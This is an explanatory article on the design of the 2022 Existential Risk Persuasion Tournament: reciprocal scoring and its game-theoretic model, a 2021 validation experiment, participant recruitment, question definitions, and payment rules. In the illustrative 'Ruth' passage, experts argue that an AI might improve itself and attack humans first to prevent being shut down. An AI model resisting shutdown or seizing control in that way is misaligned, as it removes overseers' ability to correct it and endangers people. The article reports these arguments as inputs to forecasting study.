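# The design and incentives of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

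## The problem of rewarding forecasts about 2100, and reciprocal scoring (2021 to March 2022)

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting competition about threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. It paid 169 people to estimate the chances of various disasters by dates as late as 2100. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had records of unusual accuracy on short-run questions, and 80 were experts on artificial intelligence, biological, nuclear, climate or general existential risk. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

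In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls the earlier tournaments "first-generation". They asked about short-run events that anyone could check afterwards, such as elections, economic output and the spread of a disease. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the best known of these tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators used them to identify superforecasters, roughly the top 2% of participants, who kept doing well across many topics. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years.

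In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, applied for a grant to put questions about existential catastrophe to experts and accurate forecasters. Karger explained their reasons in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024). The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his own estimates of the risks from nuclear war, AI, pandemics and other sources. Many people cited the table, though it contained one person's forecasts, mostly in fields outside his specialty. Then COVID-19 arrived, and some people said they had predicted it. Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what a large group believed about such risks, but found only a quick conference poll and some scattered policy reports. In addition,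 most of the evidence on how to elicit forecasts came from questions whose true answer lay between 20% and 80%, and the probability of extinction is presumably outside that range.

### Why the usual scoring rules fail

Organisers normally score forecasts with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster's expected score is best when she reports the probability she actually believes. Two are in common use. Write f for the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened. Then:

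Brier score = 2(1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Log score = ln(f), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3% and another puts it at 0.4%. If humanity survives, f is 0.97 for the first person and 0.996 for the second. If humanity goes extinct, f is 0.03 for the first and 0.004 for the second.

| | Forecast of 3% | Forecast of 0.4% |
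|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no extinction | 0.0018 | 0.00003 |
| Brier score, extinction | 1.88 | 1.98 |
| Log score, no extinction | −0.03 | −0.004 |
| Log score, extinction | −3.5 | −5.5 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of more than seven, which would matter a good deal to a government deciding what to spend on prevention. In the more likely case, their Brier scores differ by less than two thousandths of a point. The log rule separates them better, so Karger and colleagues recommended it for rare events. It also has no floor, so someone who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen scores minus infinity and can never recover. Karger and colleagues rejected a more drastic change, penalising underestimates of existential risk more heavily than overestimates, because it would have rewarded exaggeration. They thought policy-makers should apply any extra caution themselves, after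 receiving honest forecasts.

Neither formula solves the problem of the date, because an organiser cannot compute f until the question resolves, and "no extinction by 2100" resolves only when 2100 is over. If extinction happens sooner, nobody will be left to be paid. Promising to pay the forecasters' heirs would not help much either, because they would be paid only if humanity survived, in which case the best forecast of extinction is zero. A proper scoring rule stops being proper when one of the outcomes cancels the payment. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the same point about a firm that asks an adviser for its odds of bankruptcy and will pay only if it is still solvent. The adviser should say zero, whatever the adviser thinks.

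### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* to replace the missing outcome with the forecasts of other skilled people, which are available within days.

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them at random into two groups that have no contact.
2. Both groups research the same question, discussing it only among themselves.
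3. Each member submits a prediction of the *other* group's median forecast.
4. The organiser computes both medians and pays each member a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her number and the other group's median.

Reciprocal scoring can be done before 2100 because it compares each person's prediction with the other group's median. If that median is 2%, someone who predicted 3% has missed by one point and someone who predicted 6% has missed by four. Errors are squared, so the second counts sixteen times as much.

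Reciprocal scoring measures intersubjective accuracy, meaning skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The hope is that this is equivalent to forecasting the event itself. If the other group consists of careful people who are trying to get the answer right, then a forecaster's best guess at the group's answer is the forecaster's own best guess at the truth. The method descends from Keynes's beauty contest, in which players win by picking the faces that the other players will pick and so have no reason to care which face is prettiest. Reciprocal scoring therefore needs some argument that forecasters will settle on the truth rather than on another number they could all agree on.

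The 2021 paper gives that argument with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0, which takes no effort, 100 million, which takes a quick web search, or 500 million, which takes serious modelling. If all three write the same number they win a prize, and otherwise they get nothing. There are three simple equilibria, where no one can gain by changing only their own answer. All three write 0, all write 100 million, or all write 500 million. In each case, anyone who switched alone would lose the prize. So far, the method gives forecasters the same reward for agreeing whether or not they put in any effort.

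Two assumptions remove the bad equilibria. Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the game does, even if they do not know who. They also hold what the paper calls a common prior: everyone expects that people who study the question equally hard will reach the same answer. Now "all write 0" cannot happen, because Anna will not write 0. The only number that can win Bob and Charlie anything is the one that Anna's work leads to, and the way to find it is to do the same work. (They could still both write 0 and win nothing, since neither can rescue the match alone. High effort is the only equilibrium that pays.)

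Karger and colleagues extend this to any number of players, but the extension depends on the rule that everyone must match. In the tournament they propose, forecasters are instead paid by their distance from the other group's median. If Anna is in a group of fifty and the other 49 write 0, the group's median is 0 whatever she writes, so members of the other group do best to write 0 too. Each group therefore needs a majority of conscientious forecasters, and people need to believe that the majority is there. Within weeks, the blog Astral Codex Ten warned in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that if a tournament contains many poor forecasters, the good ones will foresee the poor answer and give it too. This risk is why Karger and colleagues insist on superforecasters, whose skill is public knowledge.

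### The model

The formal version, which draws on work by the economists Myatt and Wallace, shows what the money does. Let θ be the best possible forecast, which nobody knows. A forecaster chooses how much effort e to spend, at a cost C(e), and receives a signal θᵢ: a reading of θ with random error of variance 1/e, so that more effort buys a sharper reading. She then submits a forecast f. Her utility is

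U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everybody's forecasts, α is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for being close to the others. (In practice the researchers use the median, so that a few outliers cannot drag the target.) To find her best forecast, set the derivative of her expected utility with respect to f to zero:

α(f − E[θ | θᵢ]) + π(f − E[f̄ | θᵢ]) = 0

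which gives

f = α/(α+π) · E[θ | θᵢ] + π/(α+π) · E[f̄ | θᵢ]

This is the solution in the March 2022 report. The 2021 paper omits the division by α + π, so its weights don't add up to one.

So she reports a weighted average of her guesses about the truth and about the crowd. Her best guess at θ is θᵢ, because her signal is unbiased and is all the information she has. If the others report their signals too, their random errors cancel and the average equals θ, so θᵢ is also her best guess at f̄. Since both guesses are θᵢ, she reports θᵢ, which is what she believes, whatever the weights.

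The model also shows why an organiser would offer a prize: a larger π makes the forecaster work harder. When everyone reports honestly, both squared terms have an expected size of 1/e, so the forecaster increases effort until (α + π)/e² equals its marginal cost, C′(e). Without reciprocal scoring, the organiser cannot increase effort this way, because a payment cannot depend on θ, which no one observes.

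All this assumes that the forecasters' signals are unbiased. Suppose instead that a shared error raises every signal by two percentage points, perhaps because the forecasters all learned the subject from the same few alarming books, and that nobody knows it. If each forecaster reports her signal, the average will be two points too high, but each forecast will be as far from the average as it would have been without the error, so the organiser will pay in full for a wrong answer.

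The problem is worse for a forecaster who notices the shared error. Suppose α is 1 and π is 3. A forecaster with a signal of 5% works out that the true figure is nearer 3%, but she still expects the others to average 5%. Her best submission is ¼ × 3% + ¾ × 5% = 4.5%, which leaves out three quarters of her correction. If the organiser raises the prize to encourage more effort, she leaves out even more. Karger and colleagues concede in the 2022 report that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

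### Four ways it can go wrong

Both documents list the same four temptations to report something other than one's belief, with a remedy for each.

- A forecaster may expect the other group to be biased, and aim at the bias. The 2022 report imagines someone who decides that the others are China hawks obsessed with biological war and simply mirrors them. The remedy is to use superforecasters, whose records give no reason to expect a slant and who want to keep those records.
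- A forecaster may have private information, such as a brilliant article in an obscure language. If the other group will never see it, she does better to ignore it. The remedy is large groups that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of coming across the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.
- Forecasters may be lazy. Organisers should recruit people who value their reputation for rigour, require visible contributions to the group's discussion, and hold contests for the best rationale, the written explanation that goes with a forecast.
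- Two friends in opposite groups may agree on a number beforehand. Against this the researchers suggest keeping membership anonymous, monitoring the discussions, and using more than two groups or scoring people against randomly chosen members of the others.

The answer on private information looks the weakest. The 0.5% figure assumes that people's chances of finding the article are independent, and that one person who finds it can persuade enough of the group to move its median. These assumptions may be fair for an article, but they are much less so for expert knowledge, which colleagues from other fields are unlikely to come across and may not believe when they hear it. Lehmann also doubts whether experts under this scheme would share what only they know.

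There is some direct evidence on how people behave under reciprocal scoring. In August 2020 the researchers asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each to predict one another's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths, as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and put the average gap between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%. As the theory anticipates, four of the 19 had suspected bias in the other team and three thought they had private information. The most common reason, given by seven, was that they took their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong, which the list does not quite cover.

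The two teams agreed well on which policies would save the most lives (a rank correlation of 0.83). Nobody can check that ranking directly, because the government never adopted the policies in that form, but the baseline forecasts can be compared with reported deaths. The teams' pooled median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the reported figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, with a 95th percentile of 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. One bad surprise does not prove that the teams shared a bias, but it shows that good forecasters can agree with each other and still be far from accurate.

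### The 2021 experiment

To test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues needed questions whose answers would become known. In early June 2021 they recruited participants through Prolific, a website that supplies paid volunteers for research, and kept 1,284 after exclusions. Everyone answered the same ten questions about 30 June, on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the oil price, the S&P 500, the temperature in New York and Sydney, and the number of earthquakes. For each question they gave five numbers, ranging from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

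The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the Brier condition, the five people closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In the reciprocal condition, the $100 prizes went to the five people closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the control condition, a lottery decided the winners. The main measure was the squared error of each person's middle estimate, standardised against the control group, with lower scores being better.

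| Condition | Participants | Median error, middle estimate | Median error, all five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups performed about equally well on the main measure (p = 0.40, so chance alone would often produce a gap that large), and both clearly beat the control group. The two groups also put in similar effort. The median time spent on the survey was 44 minutes in the reciprocal group, 41 in the Brier group and 37 in the control group.

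The Brier group did better on the secondary measure, which used all five estimates (p = 0.03), but its lead may come from narrower ranges more than from better knowledge. The measure adds up the squared distance of every estimate from the truth. An honest 5% or 95% estimate should lie some way from the truth, so participants could improve their score by bunching their five numbers together. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equal on the other two.

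A more serious objection is Lehmann's argument that the experiment was closer to proxy scoring, in which an organiser scores people against a stand-in for the truth that they have good reason to trust. Participants in the reciprocal condition predicted the forecasts of 17 superforecasters whom the researchers had recruited separately, rather than one another's. An amateur who believes that the panel is much better than she is has a strong reason to try to be right. She might have less reason if she were predicting other amateurs, and the incentives differ again when superforecasters predict one another. The instructions also encouraged accuracy by telling participants that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. They said that the panel's own scores would depend on matching other superforecasters, although the researchers had actually promised the panel prizes for accuracy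 against real outcomes.

The experiment's forecasting horizon was also under four weeks. A superforecaster panel is a good proxy for the truth over that period because its members have strong track records on questions of that length, and everyone in the study could be told so. No one yet has a track record on questions about 2100. The experiment supports the claim that people will work as hard to match a trusted panel as to match reality, but it did not test whether any panel deserves that trust when forecasting eighty years ahead.

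### The plan for a hybrid tournament

Karger and colleagues posted a first version of their plan for existential-risk tournaments in January 2022, and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford published the revised report in March. The report proposes four uses for reciprocal scoring. In the simplest, called "shadowing", forecasters who answer a question that will not resolve for years also predict the other team's median answer, which the organiser can score at once. In two others, teams would use the method to judge which short-run questions are most informative about long-run risks, and to estimate how much a given policy would reduce a risk.

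The remaining job was the "Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament". Forecasts without reasons, the authors argued, persuade few policy-makers, so teams should compete to write explanations that move the other team's forecasts in the right direction. They proposed to score a rationale by how much it improved its readers' accuracy, averaging over all readers the quantity

(p − y)² − (p + Δ − y)²

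where p is a reader's forecast before seeing the rationale, Δ is the change afterwards, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A rationale that brings a reader down from 20% to 10% earns 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 if the event never comes. If it does come, the same rationale loses 0.17. Eloquence in the wrong direction costs points, which was the purpose of the formula. But it contains y, so for a question about 2100 the organiser is stuck again, and would have to fall back on some substitute for the outcome or reward persuasion without knowing whether it helped.

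That spring, Tetlock's team published an open call for what would become the XPT. Its title, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, kept the plan's name. The team asked anyone interested to answer some initial questions about existential risk by 13 May.

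## Recruiting the forecasters and writing the questions (spring 2022)

The organisers posted their call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has given existential risk a lot of attention and money. They asked for people who had studied the subject, formally or informally, and encouraged those unsure of their qualifications to apply. Participants had to spend at least three hours a week forecasting for 12 to 16 weeks. The advertised pay ran from $2,000 to $10,000, depending on each person's engagement and accuracy. For someone who did the minimum hours, $2,000 works out to between $42 and $56 an hour, which is good pay for a graduate student but probably would not attract a senior researcher at an AI company.

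The organisers also offered ten prizes of $2,000 each to people who completed the interest survey by the deadline. Applicants had a better chance of winning if they answered some of its forecasting questions more accurately. Both offers appeared in *Open Thread 222* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The organisers also advertised on Twitter and wrote to university departments, organisations working on existential risk, and research laboratories in universities and companies.

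### Choosing the participants

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that about 500 people applied to join as experts. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history. When they disagreed, the team discussed the case and a third rater decided. The organisers offered places to the applicants with the most expertise and tried to match the number of experts in each field to the number of questions about it. They ended up with 32 experts on AI, 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity as a whole, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

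These add up to 80 experts, so some of the institute's own forum posts have the totals swapped. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for example, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

Karger and his colleagues recruited superforecasters separately, contacting many of them personally and posting on the forum where superforecasters discuss what to work on next. One participant later wrote in a blog comment that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, though they had no record as one, and another suspected that the selection had not been strict. These are anonymous recollections, and the first commenter was guessing at their own classification. If the organisers misclassified people, it would matter for reciprocal scoring, which relies on everyone knowing that the target group is skilled.

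The term "expert" was also used broadly. The 80 experts included both well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories and graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. Karger called expertise an "amorphous" concept, and in their 2025 article Karger and colleagues call the two groups specialists and generalists.

### How far the experts represent their fields

About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The recruitment call probably contributed to this, since it appeared on the movement's forum with an endorsement from William MacAskill, one of its founders. People in this movement are much more likely than other researchers to have heard the case for high risk from AI, and some chose their careers because of it, though attending a meetup does not commit anyone to a view.

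The participants also reported how much time they had spent in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk. Among the experts, 44% reported more than 200 hours, or five full-time weeks, as did 11% of the superforecasters. Most of the experts had therefore spent five weeks or less on the tournament's subject, and the two groups do not divide neatly into people who work on these risks and people who don't. However, a nuclear-policy scholar or a machine-learning researcher may know a great deal that is relevant to the questions without describing their work as existential risk.

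In an appendix to their full report, the organisers concede that the people who signed up cannot be treated as representative of the experts in each field. Karger made the same point to Rodriguez and Harris, calling the group a convenience sample and the recruitment "somewhat ad hoc". He added that the experts may have been younger than people usually imagine. He would have preferred to start from a list of perhaps 2,000 people, chosen by a stated rule, and invite a sample of them. The research group AI Impacts does something like this when it surveys people who have published computer science papers about AI. With this method, readers know which population the answers come from, but the people invited still choose whether to respond, and only 17% of them answered the 2022 survey.

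One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that self-selection affected the two groups differently. Superforecasters already enter forecasting tournaments in their spare time, so joining another is normal for them. It is much less normal for an expert to spend months debating existential risk with strangers. The experts who joined may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which may also make them more receptive to arguments for high risk. The critic proposed testing this with a third group, such as academics in unrelated fields with similar demands on their time. If volunteers from that group also gave high estimates, the experts' higher estimates might be due more to temperament than to knowledge.

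Karger described two possible biases in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them, which would make the expert estimates lower than those of the field as a whole. Three superforecasters also told him that they were declining to take part because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. The gap between the groups could therefore be larger or smaller than with representative samples. Karger was less concerned about bias among the experts, because their estimates resembled those in earlier surveys, but those surveys were also voluntary and may share the same bias.

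### The question set

The team spent about six months on definitions. When Karger and his colleagues looked at earlier estimates of the risk from AI, they found that some authors meant the risk that AI would annoy people and others meant the risk of human extinction, so nobody could sensibly compare the numbers. Karger said the tournament's definition of an AI catastrophe ran to three pages.

Everyone had to answer the core questions about the risks themselves, with separate forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. One superforecaster recalled that the organisers wanted each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions. The topics included:

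- the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024;
- the date by which an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers with minimal human input, with a panel to judge if necessary;
- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, exists;
- the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

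People have argued for decades about what would count as AGI, so the organisers went as far as naming Bostrom as the judge to make sure the question had a clear resolution.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts, gives the number of questions as 59, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives 172. The larger figure probably counts each date or part of a question separately. A core question with three dates would count once in the first total and three times in the second, and 172 is just under three times 59. If 45 of the 59 were shorter-run questions, the other 14 were for everyone to answer.

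The 80 experts were spread over so many questions that some questions got few answers from specialists. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which used the tournament's forecasts of AI spending and progress, had to pool all the experts because so few AI specialists had answered. About a third of the "experts" behind those figures were neither AI experts nor general existential-risk experts. Karger later thought the team should have asked fewer questions.

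The organisers hoped that the shorter-run questions would serve as early signals of the long-run risks. This works only if people who disagree about 2100 also disagree about nearer events. They did not disagree on many of the questions, and the institute later accepted that some of its questions had failed as predictors.

### AI-caused extinction as an example

For the AI extinction question, forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by each of the three dates. A companion question covered catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years.

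The 5,000 threshold had a large effect on the arguments. In the written rationales, one team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand live in isolated tribes that need nothing from the rest of the world. Others argued that even a hostile AI would have little reason to search every small island and jungle village. Someone could accept all this, expect AI to kill 99% of humanity, and still give an extinction forecast close to zero. Their catastrophe forecast would be high, so a reader needs both forecasts to know how dangerous they think AI is.

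Attributing deaths to AI is also difficult. Some teams imagined AI designing a pathogen or drawing a country into nuclear war, and these scenarios overlap with other risks in the tournament. The forecasts for separate risks therefore need not add up to the forecast for extinction from any cause.

### What the questions left out

The tournament's core questions covered extinction and catastrophe, which left out some of what philosophers mean by existential risk. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a future in which billions of people live on but have permanently lost control of the world to AI. A member of the institute's staff, who was not there when the team chose the questions, guessed that it had settled on extinction and catastrophe because they were easier to define precisely. Organisers can, at least in principle,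 count how many people have died or survived, but they have no comparable way to count lost potential.

The drawback is that an AI takeover that killed no one would not count on either question. The tournament's numbers therefore understate the concern of a forecaster who thinks this is the main danger. Readers of the results also asked for questions about AI-backed dictatorship and about the date when humans would lose control, which could come long before any mass death.

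The institute asked about wider harms in a later study of 22 people, reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The people worried about AI and the sceptics were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe by 2100. When asked about severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low self-reported well-being, the worried group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. The researchers had changed both the outcome and the time span, so it is unclear which change brought the groups closer. Even the wider definition would not count a permanent loss of control if people reported being content with it.

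The organisers kept questions about catastrophe and extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament because the institute's funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens might spread dangerous information. They asked those questions only in separate surveys. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* lists four extinction questions, which cover extinction from any cause, from AI, from nuclear weapons, and from non-human causes other than pathogens. The 12 biological experts could argue with superforecasters about related matters, such as the use of bioweapons, but not about the central risk in their own field.

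The main tournament also had no conditional questions about AI extinction, so the organisers could not separate doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive from doubts about whether it would be dangerous. They asked a conditional question in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters who responded had given a median chance of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. When asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, they put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%. The survey did not define extinction, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the increase suggests that their estimate was low partly because of doubts about when AGI would arrive.

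### Odds and percentages

A careful definition does not help if people cannot put a number on a very small chance, so the institute tested whether several hundred members of the public, recruited through Prolific, could do so. It first asked for their estimates as percentages. It then asked for odds, in the form "1 in X", and showed them eight to ten examples of unlikely events with known probabilities.

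| Median estimate for 2100 | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% |
| Public, odds with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts in the tournament | 6% | 3% (AI experts) |

The public's estimate of extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. The format and the examples changed together, so either could have caused the fall. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. These respondents seem to have been using whatever number was available to express "extremely unlikely", which makes it hard to treat either 2% or one in 30 million as a real belief.

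The result is awkward for the tournament because the public's first answers looked so much like those of the experts and superforecasters. An institute employee, speaking personally, said the team had considered many framing effects but had spent little time on this one, and that its size had surprised them. The employee thought it had probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, and that if a change of format cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold, it would transform the results. As of his 2024 interview, Karger had not repeated the experiment on the experts or the superforecasters.

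The tournament's forecasts give the employee some support. The superforecasters' median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. For extinction from non-human causes by 2100, both groups gave about 0.004%, or one in 25,000. So participants did write very small numbers when they thought a risk was tiny, without needing a list of examples.

Like the percentage format, the background material for the AI question may have anchored the forecasts. It included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. One critic suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray far from that figure. The superforecasters had the same material and ended up at 0.38%, so the list cannot explain the forecasts by itself, though it may have influenced people more if they already trusted its sources.

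## The four stages and the payments (June to October 2022)

Participants forecast first alone, then on teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then on teams that mixed the two, and finally after reading other teams' work. One participant recalled receiving the email that opened the first stage on 15 June. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, gives 31 October as the date of the last updates. By these dates, the tournament lasted almost 20 weeks, longer than the call for participants had announced. Anyone who kept to the minimum weekly commitment would have spent about 60 hours on it.

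### From solo forecasts to mixed teams

1. Each participant made a first set of forecasts without seeing anyone else's.
2. The organisers put superforecasters on teams with other superforecasters, and experts on teams with other experts. Team members discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The members debated again and revised again.
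4. Each team looked at the forecasts and discussions of other teams, and its members could then update one last time.

At every stage, each participant had to submit and explain their own forecasts, so team members did not have to agree on a number. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the explanations came to more than five million words, or about 30,000 per participant. The organisers also surveyed participants before and after the tournament on how they would divide money and researchers among the risks, so that they could see whether people's priorities had changed.

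The solo stage came first so that participants would record their own estimates before a confident colleague's figure could influence them. In their 2022 plan, Karger and colleagues recommended borrowing from the Delphi method, in which group members write down their judgments and reasons before discussing them. They had found that even teams of superforecasters struggled to avoid too much conformity. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, promised a training module that had improved forecasters' accuracy in a randomised trial.

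Karger said the expert teams drew on all the domains, so an AI researcher's teammates in the second stage could include specialists in nuclear weapons or climate.

### One superforecaster and the AI extinction question

Imagine a superforecaster called Ruth. Her numbers are invented, but the arguments she meets are ones that Hadshar found in the teams' rationales.

In June, Ruth reads the definition of AI-caused extinction and puts the chance at 0.001% by 2030, 0.1% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. She writes a few paragraphs explaining why. For 2050 and 2100 she must also predict what the superforecasters and the AI experts will each say. She therefore gives seven numbers for this question, three beliefs and four predictions.

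Ruth then joins a team of superforecasters. One teammate points out that people have a poor record of forecasting advanced AI. Another thinks even a very capable system would fail at the logistics of killing everyone, and a third expects humans to defend themselves. Ruth lowers her 2100 forecast to 0.5%. The team writes a rationale summarising the main arguments behind its members' forecasts, including the arguments she did not accept.

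When a team of experts joins hers, Ruth hears new arguments: an AI system might improve itself until it found a method no one had thought of, it might attack first to prevent humans from shutting it down, and it would need to succeed only once. An expert adds that AI development is moving faster than AI safety research. Ruth raises her forecast to 0.7%. In the last stage, she reads in another team's rationale that AI systems may help with safety research, and she lowers her forecast to 0.6%.

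The organisers now have four forecasts from Ruth for 2100: 1%, 0.5%, 0.7% and 0.6%. They also have her explanation of each change, though people are sometimes wrong about what changed their minds.

### What the changes can show

The solo forecasts let researchers compare superforecasters with experts before either group could influence the other. They also give each person a baseline, from which researchers can measure how forecasts moved when people talked to their peers, when they talked to the other group, and when they read arguments from people they had not debated. The last measure is useful because policy-makers, too, will mostly read the arguments without being able to question the people who made them.

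The causes of these movements are harder to identify, because all the participants went through the same stages in the same order. Ruth's forecast rose by 0.2 points after the experts arrived. They may have persuaded her, but she had also had several more weeks to read, a larger team and a second round of debate. Participants also had a reason to revise their nuclear forecasts regardless of what their teammates said, because Vladimir Putin threatened to use nuclear weapons over Ukraine in September 2022.

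To isolate the effect of peer discussion, the organisers would have needed some people to continue alone through the summer. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, they merged every superforecaster group with an expert group. They could have isolated the effect of meeting the other group by merging some superforecaster teams with each other instead. To isolate the effect of seeing others' work in the last stage, they would have needed a few teams that got the extra time but did not see that work.

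The 2022 plan called it an "even-money bet" whether mixed teams would do better than teams of only specialists or only generalists. The XPT had all three kinds of team, but the mixed teams were formed from the same people a few weeks later, so a better result from them could have been due to practice.

Even simple before-and-after comparisons were impossible for many questions, because participants took on more of the 45 shorter-run questions as the tournament went on and often gave a final forecast without an early one. Karger called this a flaw. The data are better for the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, although dropouts left gaps there too.

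### What the organisers paid for

The call had advertised $2,000 to $10,000 for taking part, depending on engagement and accuracy. The organisers used different methods to reward different answers:

| What the participant supplied | What it was compared with | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecast for 2024 or 2030 | The actual outcome | Bonus after that date |
| Own forecast for 2050 or 2100 | Nothing | None |
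| Prediction of the superforecasters' answer for 2050 or 2100 | The superforecasters' forecasts | Reciprocal score |
| Prediction of the domain experts' answer for 2050 or 2100 | The domain experts' forecasts | Reciprocal score |
| Written rationale | Its quality and persuasiveness | Prizes |

For questions that would resolve soon, the organisers put part of their grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 according to a proper scoring rule. They used reciprocal scoring for questions with later resolution dates.

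Participants had to predict the forecasts of two groups with some claim to knowledge, the superforecasters and the experts in the question's field. For AI extinction, Ruth had to predict the superforecasters' median forecast and the AI experts' median. Karger contrasted this with predicting a random New Yorker's forecast, where the best answer might be 50% whatever the participant believed.

This differs from the 2021 method, in which separate groups predict each other. Ruth is a superforecaster predicting other superforecasters, which seems to be an advantage. Hadshar reports that superforecasters got better reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting one another, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts together, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity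 with the group.

Karger said XPT participants could not see the forecasts of the group they were predicting, but from the third stage they shared a team with some of its members, and in the fourth they read other teams' forecasts. Predictions made at that point partly measure how well participants listened. That is useful to measure in a tournament about persuasion, but it weakens the argument that forecasters can match the group only by working out the truth for themselves.

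### Why belief and prediction need separate answers

The organisers could have asked for one number and paid people for its closeness to the other group's median. In the reciprocal-scoring model, a forecaster reports a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. Here is an illustration with invented weights. An expert believes the chance of extinction is 3%, expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. Her best single answer is

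¼ × 3% + ¾ × 0.4% = 1.05%

A reader who sees 1.05% will take her for someone only mildly worried about extinction. Now give a superforecaster the same weights, a belief of 0.4% and the task of matching experts whom he expects to say 3%. He reports

¼ × 0.4% + ¾ × 3% = 2.35%

The superforecaster now looks more than twice as worried as the expert. If each also realises that the other is shading their answer, and adjusts for it, the two reports settle at about 1.9% for the expert and 1.5% for the superforecaster. The expert's report is again the higher one, but a disagreement of more than sevenfold has shrunk to a factor of 1.25. The payment rule would have erased most of the disagreement that the tournament was designed to study.

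Because the two questions are separate, an expert can give 3% as her own belief and 0.4% as her prediction of the other group's forecast, and lose nothing by being honest. Participants who think the other group is biased can account for that bias in their predictions and keep it out of their own forecasts.

The drawback is that nobody was paid directly for the accuracy of their own beliefs. Karger called these answers "unincentivised" and said that the institute's report focuses mainly on them. They include the tournament's headline figures for 2100. The incentives for 2100 applied instead to the predictions participants gave alongside these figures. This is easy to miss, because Hadshar lists incentives among the features that distinguish the tournament from ordinary expert surveys.

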